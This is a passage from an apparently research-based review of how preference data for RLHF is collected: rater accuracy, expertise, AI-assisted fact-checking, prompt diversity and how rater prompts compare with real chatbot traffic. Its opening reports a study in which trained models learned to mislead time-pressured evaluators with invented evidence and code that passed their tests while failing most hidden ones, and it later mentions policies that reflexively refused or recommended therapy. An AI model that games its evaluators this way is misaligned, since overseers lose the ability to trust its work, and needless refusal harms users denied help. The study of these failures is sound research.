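Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, but the models barely became more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators' judgments after training were less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training.

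The trained models had learned to fool people who checked their answers under time pressure. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong options. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed evaluators' tests. In one case, its program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

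Few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so the error rates would probably be lower with more time. Evaluators also judged one answer at a time, and they might have noticed a false argument if they had seen a correct answer next to it. But the first reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, and the policy trained with it still became more misleading. The Chatbot Arena result suggests that letting people judge answers to their own requests doesn't prevent the problem either.

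Wen and colleagues' results show that tasks beyond the raters' ability can do harm, because raters may misjudge the answers and so train the policy in the wrong direction. A prompt that the policy always fails only wastes computation. The study did not vary the difficulty of the tasks, so it can't show at what point the harm begins.

### Experts, time and reference material

Some developers match tasks to raters' expertise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used pools of specialists to label more than 40,000 samples, with prompts from real chatbot conversations. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on one benchmark and 73.7% on another, about 10 points above the previous best. Expertise may have helped, but the improvement could also have come from the prompts, the base model or the amount of data. A fair test would have specialists and generalists label the same pairs, then train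 a reward model on each set of labels.

Expertise may matter more now. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that many reward models already outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. Such labels can be expensive. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about text and images, researchers paid experts in mathematics and 30 other subjects $250 an hour. The experts still needed guidance to agree with each other, so the researchers asked them to focus on major errors and omissions, which improved agreement.

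Experts also need time. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, assigned prompts to 29 professional annotators according to their knowledge and past performance. Each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could use any tools to check facts. If two annotators disagreed, they discussed the case and could refer it to others. None of these studies varied only the time limit, so it isn't clear how much extra time would reduce errors.

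The evidence for reference material is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had the same annotators check three similar sets of preference pairs, with a different amount of help for each set. It then trained a reward model on each set and compared the model's average benchmark score with a starting score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
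| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before annotation, reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of each other, so the benefit of the guidelines could be partly chance, but the benefit of the tools is too large for that explanation. Annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and test code by having a language model run it, but they made the final decision themselves. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had language models choose the labels on their own, and the gain was only 0.1 points, so the improvement probably didn't come just from copying an AI assistant's opinion.

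### Help from AI

An AI assistant can help raters check an answer, but it can also persuade them to accept its own mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Raters recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

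On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Sending only these sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. These sentences were also harder for people, whose majority vote was right on about 82% of the others. Dividing the work this way therefore gives raters harder tasks and makes their errors look more frequent, much as difficult topics lowered agreement at Anthropic.

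The researchers then compared nine kinds of AI assistance with no assistance. Accuracy on the 280 sentences improved significantly only when raters saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. This help raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when raters were shown only the evidence.

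The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, unassisted individuals reached 82.7% accuracy, and showing them the evidence no longer helped. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of raters in each round but didn't follow a fixed group, so some of the improvement could come from changes in who took part. Still, a developer who tests an assistant once, on new raters, could keep using it after it has started to make raters less accurate.

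A broader test by Xu and colleagues in 2026 was less encouraging. They gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but only by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain therefore came mainly from people accepting good suggestions rather than catching bad ones.

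Breaking questions into smaller parts raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, though each figure is based on at most about 30 questions. It made no difference on deception-detection tasks. The researchers suggest that the smaller parts were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether someone was being deceptive.

### Answers that can be checked

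Training on tasks with checkable answers avoids relying on the rater's judgement. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

However, the check has to be thorough. The programming reward in the main experiment was also automatic, but it used only two easy tests per problem, and the policy learned to pass simple tests with incorrect programs. Developers of coding tasks may therefore gain more by writing better tests than by finding harder problems.

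Most of the requests in InstructGPT's data were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which no program can fully grade. A program can still check parts of these answers, such as whether a link works or a summary has exactly two bullet points. This leaves raters more time for the parts that need human judgement, but it doesn't help if they can't judge those parts.

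## Diversity across topics, users and raters

Even a prompt that suits both the policy and the rater can provide no information about other kinds of request. Developers therefore vary their prompts, but on a fixed budget each new kind leaves fewer judgements for the others.

### Why coverage matters

Reward models are most accurate on prompts and answers like those in their training data. Touvron and colleagues tested several reward models on different datasets of human preferences. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model from the researchers who compiled the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, agreed with people 75.7% of the time on that dataset but only 54.7% of the time on pairs of summaries. Open Assistant's reward model scored 55.0% on the Stanford data and 71.7% on the summaries. Since each model did well where the other was close to guessing, the gap can't just be due to one dataset being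 harder to predict. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, call this uneven accuracy the "barrel effect" and draw prompts from many categories to limit it.

A reward model's weak spots do more harm in reinforcement learning than in a test, because the policy moves towards whatever scores well. For example, the reward model might learn from factual questions that detailed answers are better, and so score a two-page condolence letter above a short, kind one. No rater reads the letters at this stage, so the policy keeps learning to write longer ones.

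Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran into a similar problem. At one stage, many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Workers collecting the harmlessness data picked the more harmful reply at every turn, so the data had examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies to sensitive requests. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored very well. They partly fixed this by raising the share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

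A reward model can learn a new domain without getting worse at the others. Bai and colleagues found that large reward models trained on both conversations and summaries did as well on each as models trained on that kind alone. Touvron and colleagues mixed 10% helpfulness data into the training of Meta's safety reward model, which especially improved its accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe. Small models lose more accuracy than large ones when two goals conflict. When Anthropic gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

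### Measuring diversity

The simplest way to measure diversity is to sort prompts into categories and count how many fall into each. *When Data is the Algorithm* used a language model to sort the prompts in four open preference datasets into 12 categories. Requests for information made up 37–51% of each dataset. Editing, role-play, brainstorming and planning made up 2–6% each.

A topic's percentage of a dataset can mislead because it hides the number of examples. Mathematics made up 29% of one dataset, ORPO, and 17% of a larger one, TuluDPO. Models trained on ORPO scored higher on the school problems of GSM8K, but models trained on TuluDPO scored higher on MATH, a harder benchmark. The researchers suggest that the number and quality of examples may matter more than their share. They also combined parts of five datasets into a more varied mixture, UltraMix, which was 30% smaller than TuluDPO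 and gave better results on key benchmarks. But they had also removed poor prompts and doubtful labels, so we can't credit the gain to variety alone.

Embeddings avoid the need to choose categories in advance. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, converted the opening prompts of 8,011 conversations into embeddings and used an algorithm to cluster them. It found 22 topics but left 30% of the prompts unassigned. A count of clusters therefore omits the most unusual prompts, which may add the most variety. Clusters also tend to follow subject matter rather than the type of task, so a request to summarize an article on abortion could be grouped with a question about whether abortion is wrong.

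Another approach looks at the wording. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, defined the diversity of a set of prompts as

(distinct two-token sequences / all two-token sequences) × √(number of prompts)

They trained models on sets of 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, and the models' reward scores rose almost linearly with this measure. The fit was much closer than with the number of prompts. But the square root alone would explain some of the closer fit, because it reflects the diminishing returns from adding prompts.

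A second experiment tested the effect of wording more directly. The researchers added 6,000 prompts to an existing 6,000, choosing them either at random or for low overlap with the existing ones. The low-overlap prompts gave higher reward scores in five of six settings, but the average gain was only about 0.25 points on scores of 52 to 55. Low overlap is also a flawed measure of diversity, because random characters, spelling mistakes and rewordings of the same request all create new sequences.

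The number of people who wrote the prompts, though also easy to count, is a poor measure of topic diversity, because 5,000 customers might all want product descriptions while one person might ask about many subjects. The count also doesn't show how unevenly people contribute, which per-user caps address.

A developer can also check whether a new prompt resembles the training set. Bai and colleagues recorded a language model's internal activity on helpfulness prompts, then measured how far its activity on other prompts was from the usual pattern. The best version of this method used no harmful examples, yet it placed a harmful prompt farther away than a helpful one in about 85% of random pairings. The method could flag gaps in coverage, but the reward model may still judge an unusual prompt correctly.

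### More prompts or more answers per prompt

After reading a prompt, a rater can compare two answers and go to the next prompt, or rank several answers to the same one. For Llama 2, Meta had raters compare two answers, mainly to maximize the variety of prompts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers to collect comparisons faster.

A ranking provides less information than its number of pairs suggests. If a rater places A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C. There are K! possible orders of K answers, so a ranking contains at most as much information as log₂(K!) independent yes/no choices. For nine answers that is 18.5, about half the 36 pairs. The table shows three ways to use a budget of 36,000 answers.

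| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Pairs | Maximum information, in yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 54,000 | about 41,000 |
| 9 | 4,000 | 144,000 | about 74,000 |

Ranking looks far better by this count, which includes only the effort of reading. Sorting nine answers can also take 19 or more comparisons. If comparing takes up most of the rater's time, judging one pair of answers from each of 19 prompts would provide about as much information and cover many more prompts. Ranking has the clearest advantage when prompts are long, since the rater reads each one only once.

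Song and colleagues tested this trade-off with a fixed number of labelled answers. They started with Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, which have two answers per prompt, and added two more answers to each prompt from other language models. A reward model then ranked all the answers. One training method used the whole ranking, and the other was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the top answer. A second reward model scored the results.

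| Model and training method | 24,000 prompts, 2 answers each | 16,000 prompts, 3 answers each | 12,000 prompts, 4 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, whole ranking | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, top answer only | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, whole ranking | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, top answer only | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Using fewer prompts with more answers each gave better results in every comparison. Four answers per prompt also beat two in all four settings when the researchers cut the budget to an eighth, and GPT-4's judgements of the LLaMA models showed the same pattern. For OPT-1.3B trained on whole rankings, doubling the prompts from 12,000 to 24,000 with two answers each added 1.0 points, while doubling the answers per prompt from two to four added 2.5.

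This is weaker evidence for a developer who pays people to rank answers. A reward model can rank four answers as easily as two, but a person needs more time and may become less consistent. The extra answers also came from new sources, so the best of four was probably better than the best of two. That could explain the gains from training on the top answer, regardless of how many prompts were used.

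Most importantly, the training and test prompts all came from one dataset. Another 12,000 prompts of the same sort may add little once the first 12,000 have covered the main kinds. The experiment doesn't show the effect of adding prompts from a domain the first set lacked, and covering such domains is the main reason to want diversity. A developer could reasonably cover the important kinds of request first, then spend more on answers within each.

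This trade-off mostly disappears in the reinforcement learning stage, where prompts need no human judgement. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and had a language model write another 369,000, showing it about ten good human prompts at a time. They found that the policy learned about equally efficiently from both kinds, and they combined the two for greater diversity. However, prompts that imitate existing ones may not add many new kinds of task.

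### The people behind the judgements

Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 workers on Mechanical Turk produced roughly 80% of the data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 115 annotators in the dataset Anthropic released. If the early pattern held throughout, and the 20 contributed equally, two randomly chosen comparisons would come from the same person about 3% of the time. A dataset with only 31 equally active people would have the same rate, so the released data would be considerably less varied than the count of 115 suggests.

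Two later projects recruited far more people. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM from conversations with 1,500 participants. Zhang and colleagues at Meta collected the Community Alignment dataset in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| Dataset | People | Comparisons | Average per person | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 1% |
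| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 66% |

A reward model trained on a small team's judgments can also predict the preferences of people outside that team. Ouyang and colleagues split OpenAI's contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested how well they predicted the preferences of the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the groups used in training to 69.6% on the new group. But OpenAI had hired all these contractors through the same two companies and given them the same instructions, and most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The test therefore can't show how well the models would predict the preferences of people from other backgrounds.

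In PRISM, the topics people asked about varied somewhat with their background. Participants were born in 75 countries, and each was asked to hold two conversations on anything they liked, two about their values, and two about something controversial. Women and non-binary people brought up gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people brought up elections and travel more often than younger ones. Participants from the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region. Kirk and colleagues tested the links between personal background and topic, accounting for the type of conversation, and found that 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance.

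Instructions also strongly affected which topics came up. When participants could ask anything, they tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture. The values and controversy instructions led to more conversations about religion, relationships, abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. People from different backgrounds often asked similar things. In 84% of small groups of similar prompts, the mix of backgrounds was at least as varied as random sampling would produce. A developer could therefore get a wide range of topics from a fairly uniform group by varying the instructions, but not a wide range of opinions about the answers.

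Preferences also differed between groups. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 language models by participants' ratings. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings, and differences in topic could explain some of it too. But participants still disagreed when they asked almost the same question, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

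To see how relying on a narrow group of raters might affect other people, the researchers let samples of participants choose one model for everyone. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated lower. Compared with representative samples, samples of 100 white Americans chose models that did slightly better with the US population as a whole but worse with people who weren't white, so a better average can hide a worse result for a minority. No model satisfied everyone, and even the most popular was the top choice of US participants only 45% of the time it appeared.

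Zhang and colleagues found that recruiting varied raters achieves little if the answers are all alike. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries, using everyday prompts such as requests for travel recommendations. They chose three of the four answers to each prompt to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within each country, so balancing raters by country wouldn't capture most of the disagreement. However, ordinary answers might divide people less than answers chosen to bring out differences in values.

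They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. The models consistently leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the human participants. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from one model contained any that leaned towards traditional values. Someone who is grieving might prefer a reply that draws on their faith, but a rater can't express that preference if all four replies are secular.

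To fix this, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. They tested the effect on training using prompts from PRISM, and had GPT-4o choose answers as someone with particular values would. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers barely moved the models towards those values, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70–90% of comparisons. Varied answers also make better use of the budget, since four answers that make the same choices aren't worth much more than one.

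When people submit their own prompts, each person judges answers to a different prompt, which makes it harder to tell why raters disagree. Community Alignment therefore included assigned prompts as well as submitted ones, and at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. To save money, OpenAI had only one person rate most of its comparisons for InstructGPT. Using more raters per prompt leaves fewer judgements for new prompts, but it can show whether a 60–40 split comes from careless rating or from two groups who want different things.

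### Prompts missing from the training data

No developer can cover every kind of request in training, so it matters how well the model handles the kinds left out. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English and very little of it was code, but Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. When asked in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it wrote one, while GPT-3 produced more story prompts. InstructGPT also explained the purpose of a list in a short program, though not quite correctly.

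These examples suggest that a model can learn to follow instructions in general and apply this to abilities it already has from pretraining. But the researchers chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred. They also found that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. The data included prompts in at least 20 languages other than English, so these languages were "very rare" but not absent.

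Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more systematic test. They took models already trained on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF training, with feedback that contained almost no code. The models then wrote short programs for HumanEval, a benchmark that runs each program to check it. The larger models improved modestly and the smaller ones got worse. Showing the largest model a few examples instead of giving it RLHF worked slightly better, and RLHF gave no advantage when the prompt included faulty code.

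The result shows that leaving code out of the feedback needn't damage a large model's coding ability, but not that the reward model could judge code well. HumanEval checks whether a program works, while a user might also care whether the code is readable or the explanation suits a beginner. Feedback on conversations alone gives little evidence about those preferences.

Training directly on the missing domain can help much more. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, code-only preference pairs raised a Llama model's HumanEval score from 57.9% to 70.7%, compared with 67.2% for the broader TuluDPO dataset. But the code-only training also lowered the model's score on a set of science questions from 55.0% to 45.1%. A Qwen model gained about 12 points on HumanEval from the same code data without losing anything on the science questions, so whether narrow data hurts performance elsewhere depends on the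 model.

Gaps can also exist within a well-covered language and topic. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the idea. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few training prompts contained false premises, and thought that deliberately collecting difficult examples would help, but they didn't test this. Counting prompts by category wouldn't reveal such a gap, because the sock question would count as ordinary question answering.

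The clearest failure occurred where good behaviour in one domain was bad behaviour in another. Bai and colleagues trained reward models only on helpfulness comparisons, and the models did significantly worse than chance when tested on harmlessness. They had learned to favour the answer that did more of what the user asked, which is often the wrong choice when the request is harmful. Models trained only on harmlessness comparisons failed in the same way when tested on helpfulness. A developer who can't cover everything should therefore prioritise requests that call for different behaviour from the rest, even if they are rare.

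## Whether submitted tasks match what customers ask for

To find the gaps in a set of prompts, a developer needs to know what people will ask the finished model. The most direct check would be to sort one company's rater prompts and customer requests into the same categories and compare each category's share. No developer appears to have published this comparison. The evidence comes from a test on customers' prompts, researchers' impressions of prompts by hired writers, and comparisons of public chat logs with private ones.

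### Models tested on customers' prompts

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they hadn't used in training. They used the same kind of prompts to test models they had fine-tuned on the public task collections FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model's in 79%, each with a margin of error of four points.

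OpenAI's model trained only on demonstrations is fairer to compare with FLAN and T0. It beat FLAN in about 70% of comparisons and T0 in about 73%. It was trained on about 13,000 prompts, while FLAN and T0 were each trained on about a million examples.

Contractors had written 89% of those 13,000 prompts, and training on them prepared a model for customers' requests better than training on far larger public collections did. This is modest evidence in favour of submitted tasks. Part of the gap could come from the answers, though, because contractors wrote full replies, whereas the classification tasks in public collections often call for a single word. A model trained on single-word answers will do badly when a customer wants a story.

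Public collections such as FLAN favour classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of the prompts customers typed into the Playground. If companies' production traffic contained far more classification, such as sorting support tickets, FLAN would match real use better than it matches the Playground prompts.

Customers also adapt their prompts to the model they expect to use. Ouyang and colleagues ran a second test on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, which were generally not phrased as instructions. The results for InstructGPT and GPT-3 barely changed, so InstructGPT's lead didn't depend on customers having written the prompts for it.

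### Prompts from hired writers

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared the company's models with skilled human writers. They hired people on Upwork who had good reviews for earlier writing work, showed them some examples, and asked them to write both sides of a nearly ideal conversation between a person and an assistant. The models then wrote their own versions of the final reply. Crowdworkers preferred the reply from the model trained to be helpful and harmless to the writer's reply 56% of the time, and the reply from the model trained only to be helpful 51% of the time.

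The researchers advised caution about this result because many of the writers' prompts struck them as "softball questions". For example, one writer asked the assistant for everything it knew about fracking, a common and vague question that a model can easily answer well. The researchers also found many of the conversations not especially realistic, meaning they wouldn't expect a person to get much practical value from that kind of help.

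This was an informed judgement, since the researchers had spent tens or hundreds of hours talking to models. But they didn't report how many of the prompts were too easy, and they didn't compare them with a sample of real requests. Anthropic had no customer conversations to use, because it didn't release Claude to the public until 2023. The researchers' experience may even have misled them, because people who test models for a living look for demanding questions, while ordinary users ask plenty of easy ones.

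Later data make some of the writers' prompts look more realistic. One writer asked for corrections to a short, badly spelled paragraph about a shopping trip. According to the newsletter forklightning, research published in 2025 found that 10.6% of ChatGPT messages were requests to edit or critique text the user provided. A representative set of prompts needs to include common requests, even those whose answers have little practical value to the user.

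The experiment's one piece of measured evidence is that the comparisons with writers ranked Anthropic's two models differently than crowdworkers' ordinary conversations did. Bai and colleagues presumed that the writers' prompts differed from what crowdworkers usually asked. If so, two groups doing paid work for the same company submitted noticeably different tasks, and at least one group's tasks must have differed somewhat from real use.

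Anthropic used the writers' conversations for evaluation, so the "softball" description doesn't apply to the crowdworkers' prompts that trained its models.

### Tasks that people rarely invent

The clearest mismatch is that the crowdworkers' prompts included almost no code. Anthropic never asked the workers to test its models' programming ability, and Bai and colleagues thought most of the workers had little coding expertise. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) later analysed a million conversations from one week in October 2024 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Web and mobile app development alone made up more than 10% of those conversations.

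Part of this gap exists because models were much worse at programming in 2022, so fewer people would have asked them for code then. But the gap also reflects raters' skills, which limit the tasks they submit. Someone who can't program is unlikely to ask why a function returns the wrong value.

Editing may be underrepresented for a different reason. Its share of 2–6% in the datasets that *When Data is the Algorithm* examined is well below forklightning's 10.6% for ChatGPT. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that almost a quarter of prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that companies give their employees, asked for edits to a text. The studies define editing differently, so the exact ratios mean little, but raters may submit fewer editing tasks because they must first write a text that needs editing, whereas employees can paste in a draft they already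 have.

Prompt length fits this explanation. *WildChat* (2024) introduced a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations and compared it with five other datasets, including OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote their prompts for the project. WildChat had the longest prompts of the six. People who want help with a document often paste in the whole thing, which someone inventing a request has little reason to do.

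### Public chat logs as samples of users

Because companies keep most of their logs private, many researchers treat public logs as examples of real use. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI". WildChat's creators offered free access to OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models, to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar collection from the operators of Chatbot Arena. Users in both datasets wrote prompts for their own reasons, without pay or instructions, but visitors to a free research chatbot may differ from a company's customers.

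Tamkin and colleagues used a system called Clio to compare both datasets with Claude.ai. Clio uses a language model to summarize each conversation, then groups similar summaries and arranges the groups into broader categories. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it assigned the right broad category 94% of the time.

Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in all three sources, but the other common uses differed. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more prompts that tested what a model could do or would refuse, including a large group of requests for sexual, hateful or abusive text. *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for browsing the two public datasets, also found a distinct group of Midjourney requests in WildChat, and a group of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A developer who checked only the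 share of coding prompts might have treated the three sources as interchangeable.

The same method would work on raters' prompts. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense can't be the reason developers haven't published such a comparison.

A few very active users can also distort a public log. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to find requests for fiction in 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, and it found them in 34%. Among the users who asked for fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and some requested versions of the same story for months. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%.

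The better share to target depends on whether the developer wants to give equal weight to every request or to every person, as with OpenAI's cap on prompts per user.

### WildChat compared with Bing Copilot

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) make the most detailed comparison of a public log with a commercial one. They studied 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, over six months in 2024. They grouped these users and those in WildChat, the public log, by how many days they were active, and had a language model label the subject and purpose of each conversation. The table shows the percentage of conversations on each of several subjects.

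| Subject | Bing, active 1–10 days | Bing, active 26 days or more | WildChat, active 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Professional writing and editing | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Entertainment | 4.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Shopping | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Even WildChat's occasional users asked about programming and creative writing more often than Bing's most active users did. WildChat's occasional users also asked about travel less than a fifth as often as Bing's occasional users did.

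To compare all the categories at once, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of each category in two datasets, and M is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

The divergence is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. For subjects, the divergence between WildChat and Bing was 0.28 for Bing's least active users and 0.19 for its most active. For purposes, such as looking up a fact or generating text, it was 0.34 for the least active users and 0.26 for the most active. Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that WildChat contains too many heavy, highly proficient users to represent typical conversations with AI.

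Bing Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it belongs to a search engine. At the start of the study, 62.4% of its conversations were simple factual lookups, so some of the gap reflects the difference between a search tool and a general chatbot. These figures matter more to a developer building a search assistant than to one building a writing assistant. They also matter for research that trains models on WildChat. RIP, the prompt filter described earlier, gave large improvements on WildChat prompts, but it might remove different prompts from a search engine's log.

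Bing's mix of requests changed quickly. By the end of the six months, lookups had fallen to 49.2% of conversations, and text generation had risen from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users hardly changed their habits, and most of the shift came from new users, who asked for different things from the beginning. Prompts from a product's first customers can therefore become unrepresentative even if those customers keep asking for the same things.

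### What Arena data can show

Chatbot Arena's creators describe its prompts as diverse. They sorted the prompts into 600 topic clusters, and no cluster contained more than about 1% of them.

This is good evidence of variety, but it can't show whether the prompts match real use, because it doesn't compare them with real requests. Suppose 10% of customers' requests are about tax and 1% are about poetry. A dataset with 1% tax and 10% poetry, and the same share of every other topic, has an identical list of cluster sizes. Any measure of diversity based only on those sizes will give the dataset and the customers' requests the same score, although the dataset has far too much poetry and too little tax.

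A large category can also go unnoticed if it is split across many small clusters. If 60 of the 600 clusters were about programming and each contained 0.5% of the prompts, programming would make up 30% of the dataset.

Arena prompts may differ from customers' requests. Gupta and colleagues think the site's game-like contest between anonymous models probably changes what people ask. For example, people may ask riddles because they are a good way to tell two models apart, even though few people need riddles solved at work.

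The tools a model can use also affect the prompts people write. *Search Arena* (2025) introduced about 24,000 conversations in which the competing models could search the web. Models in Text Arena, the original version, couldn't, and neither could those in WildChat, whose prompts were on average about ten times as long as Search Arena's. A few pasted documents could account for much of WildChat's average, but it's plausible that people type short questions into a search tool. Prompts from Text Arena could therefore be a poor match for a search assistant, even though both arenas collect votes similarly.

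### What people ask commercial assistants

OpenAI's research on the consumer version of ChatGPT shows more directly what one product's users ask for. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarizes the results for June 2025. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, made up 29% of messages. Seeking information and writing each made up 24%, and computer programming only 4.2%. Writing had fallen from 36% and information seeking had risen from 14%, so prompts collected to match the earlier mix would have had too much writing by June 2025.

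People also ask for less original writing than the category suggests. Forklightning points out that editing and translation, which start from the user's own text, made up more than half of the writing messages. But in InstructGPT's data, generation was nearly seven times as common as rewriting.

New features can also change what customers ask for. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) reports that the share of messages about making, analysing or finding images and other media rose to 7.8% after the release of a new image generator in April 2026. Guidance, writing and information seeking were still the leading uses.

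Counts and colleagues estimated that 82–89% of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat use was for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT. When they matched their categories to ChatGPT's by hand and looked only at ChatGPT's work messages, writing was the most common use of both products, but the shares for seeking information and practical guidance were nearly reversed between the two. About a third of the information requests to Copilot concerned the user's own company. A rater outside the company would struggle to invent such a request and wouldn't have the documents needed to check the answer.

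The mix of prompts also differed widely between occupations. Programming made up 20% of prompts from software and IT staff and 2% of those from marketing and advertising staff. A developer that used the average for all employees would train its model on too little programming for the first group and too much for the second.

How important a task looks can also depend on whether a developer counts messages or users. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations that used ChatGPT Enterprise, each about six months after it adopted the product. More than half of active users worked on documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half did technical digital work. These tasks also made up a large share of all messages. Many users did legal and financial tasks too, but those tasks accounted for relatively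 few messages. A random sample of messages would therefore contain few legal questions, even though many employees ask them.

A sample of messages would also give extra weight to junior employees, because early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same organization.

### Comparing the categories

The table puts the main figures side by side. The rows don't add up to 100% because they leave out other categories.

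| Source of prompts | Writing and editing | Information and advice | Programming and technical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's reward-modelling set, mostly from customers | Generation 45.6%, rewriting 6.6% | Question answering 15.0% | No separate category |
| Bing Copilot, September 2024 | Text generation 11.6% | Lookup 49.2%, more complex research 19.2% | Counted by subject instead |
| WildChat, August 2024 | Text generation 55.3% | Lookup 16.6%, more complex research 11.3% | Counted by subject instead |
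| Claude.ai, October 2024 | 6–10% | Research 6–10%, education 6–10% | Web and app development over 10% |
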